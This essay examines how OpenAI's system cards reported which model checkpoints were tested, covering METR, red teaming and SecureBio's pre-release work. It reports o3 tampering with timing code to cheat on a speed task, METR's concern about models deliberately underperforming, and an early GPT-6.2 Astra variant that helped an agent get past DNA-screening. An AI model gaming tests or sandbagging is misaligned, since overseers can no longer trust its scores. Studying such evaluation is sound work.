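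The exceptions OpenAI listed all relied on people. In one persuasion test, for instance, evaluators gave 3,000 ratings to arguments written by people and by models. The other two persuasion tests needed no human judges, because o3-mini talked to another model. In one, it tried 1,000 times to persuade GPT-4o to hand over imaginary money. OpenAI said these automated tests used the launched version. But the effort of testing with people cannot fully explain which tests used the earlier version, because the rest of the testing, which OpenAI said used the final model, also included slow work by human experts. In one such test, 46 biology experts compared answers from several models with answers written by people.

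The red teamers' results are a good example of when testing an older checkpoint is enough. The red teamers compared anonymous answers from three models and judged which were safer. o3-mini beat GPT-4o 73% to 83% of the time, depending on who did the rating, but beat o1 only 50% to 52% of the time. A little more training would hardly have reversed the first result, but it could have put either model ahead in the second. OpenAI concluded only that o3-mini was comparable to o1, which was fairly safe to apply to a later checkpoint.

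OpenAI's statement that everything else used the final model was not quite right. The higher of o3-mini's two scores on SWE-bench Verified, the test behind its Medium rating for autonomy, came from a non-final checkpoint. The launch candidate scored below o1, which had been rated Low. The Medium rating therefore probably depended heavily on a version customers never received.

In this case the mismatch led to a more cautious rating, because OpenAI applied the higher rating to the product. OpenAI had written that "o3-mini" meant the launched checkpoint unless otherwise noted, and it noted the exception beside the score. But someone who read only the list at the front would have missed the exception that mattered most for the rating.

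### GPT-4.5 and METR's week of access

Four weeks later, OpenAI left the scope section out of the GPT-4.5 card and went back to a general warning that figures for the production model "may vary slightly". It described the tested versions in the preparedness section instead, saying it had run automated tests throughout training and on early post-trained checkpoints, followed by "a final automated eval sweep on the launched model".

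The final sweep of tests addressed the most serious complaint about o1, that OpenAI had not run its dangerous capability tests on the model it released. But it was still unclear which round of testing produced each published score. Scores from the final sweep would describe the model customers were using, while the highest score from any checkpoint would describe that model less accurately but be a more cautious guide to the risk.

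OpenAI also replaced direct human red teaming with sets of attacks drawn from its earlier work on o3-mini and deep research. A developer can run saved attacks on a final checkpoint without recruiting testers again, but the attacks were made for a different model. On the set created for o3-mini, GPT-4.5 avoided unsafe output 51% of the time and o3-mini 26%. OpenAI expected o3-mini's low score because testers had built the set against that model alone. GPT-4.5 might well have done worse against testers who could look for its own weaknesses.

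METR had access to an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5 for seven days. OpenAI also shared some internal test results and helped METR interpret them. METR ran quick experiments with a scaffold optimised for o1. The model performed between GPT-4o and o1, in line with the results OpenAI had shared. METR estimated a time horizon of around 30 minutes, meaning the model could complete tasks of about that length half the time.

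The two sets of results agree, which is mildly reassuring. Their agreement would be harder to explain if OpenAI's figures came from the final model and late training had changed that model a lot. But OpenAI chose which results to share and did not say in its account of METR's work which version they came from.

OpenAI does not explain in its summary how using an earlier checkpoint affected METR's conclusions. It does report METR's broader reservation that outsiders can give only limited assurances about safety if they test a model only after it has been fully trained. They may also need to test during development, check whether a model is deliberately underperforming, or allow for known gaps in elicitation. Critics of the o1 card wanted later tests, on the version that customers would get, while METR argued that late tests were not enough. The two demands are compatible because a model can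 be dangerous inside a company before it has any customers.

METR also began publishing its reports sooner. According to METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, its o1 report is dated January 31, 2025, eight weeks after the model's launch. Its GPT-4.5 report has the same date as OpenAI's system card for that model.

### The Financial Times report

On April 11, 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups just days to evaluate its models. It cited eight people familiar with the matter, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). One former technical employee stated the complaint about o1 as a general rule, saying it is bad practice to release a model "different from the one you evaluated," as quoted by Outsource Accelerator.

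OpenAI answered that its checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* also reported that the company pointed to its automated tools and its testing of "near final" models. This was essentially its defence for o1, and it had the same weakness, because without a measurement outsiders can learn little more from "nearly identical" than they could from "incremental".

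By then, the former employee's criticism was partly out of date, if OpenAI's account of its final sweep on GPT-4.5 was accurate. It still applied to METR's access and to the red teaming of o3-mini. The reported lack of time probably made the problem worse for outsiders. A group with a week to test a model can barely adapt its scaffold to one checkpoint, let alone a second. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told reporters that no law required companies to tell the public what their models could really do.

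### The second framework and the o3 card

OpenAI published the second version of its Preparedness Framework four days after the article. The 2023 version had left open whether OpenAI could reuse an earlier judgement after training a model further. The new version made reuse the default for fine-tuned models below High, unless there was reason to believe their capabilities had increased significantly.

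That is a reasonable way to avoid weeks of testing after every small update. But it depends on someone noticing that capabilities have increased, and usually only OpenAI can compare the two versions before a release. The word "significantly" also leaves about as much room for judgement as "non-trivial" did in 2023.

OpenAI first applied the new framework to o3 and a smaller model, o4-mini, in April 2025. The *OpenAI o3 and OpenAI o4-mini System Card* (2025) reported that neither model reached High in any of the three tracked categories, and it did not assign Low or Medium ratings. The most likely mistake with o1 was a Low rating for autonomy that should have been Medium. Readers would not see a mistake like that under the new system, because either level would be reported as below High. They would also learn less about how close a model was to the High threshold.

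OpenAI again described tests on intermediate checkpoints and a final automated sweep, this time on the launch candidates. It did not list the checkpoints, but it labeled some individual results. The o3 launch candidate reproduced 44% of the code changes in the test on which o3-mini had scored 0%. The best SWE-bench Verified score, 71%, came from a "helpful-only" version of o3, which OpenAI had trained not to refuse requests. Labeling individual scores is arguably more useful than listing checkpoints at the front, but OpenAI did not label them consistently and attributed the hacking results, for instance, only to "o3".

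OpenAI wrote that o3 and o4-mini did significantly better on those hacking tests than its earlier reasoning models because they used tools better and could make use of long attempts. Discussing a more realistic hacking exercise, it also mentioned better instruction following. In the revised o1 card, OpenAI had treated better format and instruction following as a reason to think that the old results still applied. Here it gave closely related improvements as a reason for higher scores on a dangerous capability. Because o3 was a new model and not a late checkpoint of o1, its gains were probably much larger than those between o1 checkpoints. Even so, OpenAI's explanation supports roon's view that such skills affect the scores.

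OpenAI wrote that it gave outside testers early checkpoints as well as the final launch candidates, but it described METR's 15 days of work as an evaluation of earlier checkpoints. Red teamers who tested the models with images used several checkpoints of each model, and OpenAI combined their ratings, so the figures do not describe any single version. If the models became safer during that testing, the figures would make the released versions look slightly less safe than they were.

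METR estimated that the version of o3 it tested tried to cheat on about 1% of attempts. In one task, which was to speed up a computation, the model successfully tampered with the timing code in 5 of 24 attempts. Tests of one checkpoint are a weaker guide to another checkpoint's habits than to its knowledge, because a developer can train habits like this away or strengthen them by accident. The released o3 may therefore have cheated more or less often than the version METR tested.

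OpenAI also reported the models' thinking time inconsistently, which had been part of the complaint about o1 pro. It specified high reasoning effort for PaperBench, which tests whether a model can reproduce published AI research, but gave no setting in its written descriptions of the other preparedness tests. Readers therefore could not easily tell which scores might rise in a mode that uses more computation.

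The table compares how OpenAI identified the tested versions in the revised o1 card and the three that followed.

| Model | How OpenAI identified the versions | Tested on the final version | Tested on an earlier version | Reason for relying on the earlier results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 (revised card) | List of two checkpoints | Safety, chain-of-thought and multilingual tests | Preparedness tests and external red teaming | Same base model, with only incremental post-training in between |
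| o3-mini | List of two checkpoints | Nearly everything else | Red teaming, two human persuasion tests and SWE-bench Verified with internal tools | Same base model, with small post-training improvements; risk recommendations still valid |
| GPT-4.5 | Descriptions in the text | Final automated preparedness sweep | METR's tests and some preparedness tests | None given with METR's results |
| o3 and o4-mini | Descriptions in the text and labels on some results | Final automated preparedness sweep | METR's tests, some preparedness tests and part of the image red teaming | None given |

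After o1, a larger share of testing was done on final versions, but OpenAI explained less about the tests that still used earlier ones. It may have thought the final round of tests made an explanation unnecessary. That reasoning is fair for automated tests, but the final round could not replace the work of METR and the red teamers.

### Comparison scores and corrections

A released model's name can also refer to more than one version. In the GPT-4.5 card, OpenAI reported that o1 answered 55% of the questions correctly on PersonQA, a test of facts about people, and made things up 20% of the time. Less than two months later, in the o3 card, OpenAI reported 47% and 16% for o1 on the same measures.

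As in the o3-mini card, OpenAI warned that comparison figures came from the latest versions of older models and might vary slightly, but an eight-point fall in accuracy is more than slight. OpenAI may have changed o1, the test or the way it ran the test, and the two cards do not give enough detail to tell which. For the same reason, o1's scores in later cards do not reliably show how the model OpenAI launched in December 2024 performed.

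OpenAI explained this more clearly in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which states that scores published at launch reflect the version OpenAI tested at the time, while comparison scores in newer cards may reflect later versions. Naming the later version beside each score would have been better still.

The company also became more open about corrections. The o3 page has a note dated July 28, 2025 about revised results on a software engineering test, and another about a section on the model's reasoning that OpenAI added on April 24, 2026. But the publication date on the page is March 1, 2024, more than a year too early. In the added section, OpenAI wrote that it was assessing "GPT-5.2 Thinking", although the results that follow are for o3. The sentence was probably left over from another card. This small mistake could mislead readers about which model OpenAI tested.

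The GPT-6 Astra card, published on September 3, 2026, opens with a change log. In the first entries, dated September 9, OpenAI clarified how its alignment tests related to the model's training. On September 22, it logged a correction to the model's scores on a health benchmark because it had set up the earlier tests wrongly. If the o1 card had included a log like this, Johnston would not have needed archived copies to work out when OpenAI added the list of checkpoints.

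### The newest models

OpenAI now publishes separate safety documents for at least some updated models. Its *Update to GPT-5 System Card*, dated December 11, 2025, described the approach to reducing risks from GPT-5.2 as largely the same as for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. This claim was about safeguards and did not mean that the older models' test scores applied to GPT-5.2. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna*, which OpenAI published on October 7, 2026 for updated versions of two models, includes sections on jailbreaks, hallucinations and alignment. By contrast, OpenAI had covered the capabilities of the December 17 snapshot of o1 in one clause of an announcement to developers.

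OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 as a limited preview, and wrote in the preview's system card that it would continue testing and working with partners before releasing the models more broadly. A staged release can give testers more time before most customers get access, though the company may change the model again in the meantime.

To try to make up for its limited view of GPT-5, METR sent OpenAI an "assurance checklist". METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that its results were not misleading. A checklist is an easy way to ask what changed between the tested model and the released one, but its value depends on the developer answering accurately, since METR cannot check everything itself.

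The best recent evidence on how results carry over from one model version to another comes from SecureBio, an organisation that tests AI models for biological risks. It had access to GPT-6.2 Astra from October 26, 2026, before the public release on November 17. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes several variants built on the same underlying checkpoint with different safeguards. In one test, an agent tries to get past the screening that companies use to catch orders for dangerous DNA. The first variant refused only 2.1% of these requests with OpenAI's separate biological classifiers switched off. Earlier pre-release models had refused all of them.

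SecureBio reported the problem on October 30. OpenAI supplied updated launch candidates on November 6, and the new variant with the classifiers off refused every request. SecureBio delivered its final report four days before the release. The variants with full production safeguards had blocked every request throughout, so ordinary users probably would never have gotten this help. The model's own refusals still mattered, because someone might get past the classifiers with a jailbreak, or OpenAI might switch them off for trusted customers.

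The variants differed far less in knowledge than in how often they refused to answer. On a test of practical virology, all four scored between about 59% and 62%, excluding questions they refused. The first variant's score would therefore have been a good guide to the later variants' scores, but its refusal rate would have been a very poor guide to theirs. OpenAI changed the refusals on purpose, and the similar knowledge scores support its argument that knowledge carries over between closely related versions.

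Listing the tested checkpoints, the remedy OpenAI adopted after o1, would not have been enough to tell these variants apart. SecureBio described them as sharing a checkpoint, yet one refused 2.1% of the requests and another refused them all. For tests of safeguards, readers also need to know which protections were switched on.

OpenAI's ratings for its newest models are much higher than o1's. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's conclusion that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol are both Critical for cybersecurity and High for biological and chemical risks. Astra is also the first released model that OpenAI rates High for AI self-improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the biological tests used to assess High from those used to assess Critical. The o1 card did not indicate which tests applied to which threshold.

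At these levels, early checkpoints can themselves be dangerous. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for cybersecurity and wrote that its framework required safeguards even for internal use. It encrypted the model's checkpoints, restricted access to them and ran alignment tests before allowing wider use within the company. OpenAI had used an earlier checkpoint of o1 mainly as a stand-in for the product, but with a model like Astra it also has to test early versions for the risks they pose before release.

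GPT-6.2 Astra is already rated Critical for cybersecurity, the top level, so a late gain in capability cannot raise that rating. Such a gain could still matter for biology, where Mowshowitz doubted that the models had reached Critical but was not confident about it. It could also matter for GPT-6.2 Sol's self-improvement rating, which OpenAI judged to be below High.
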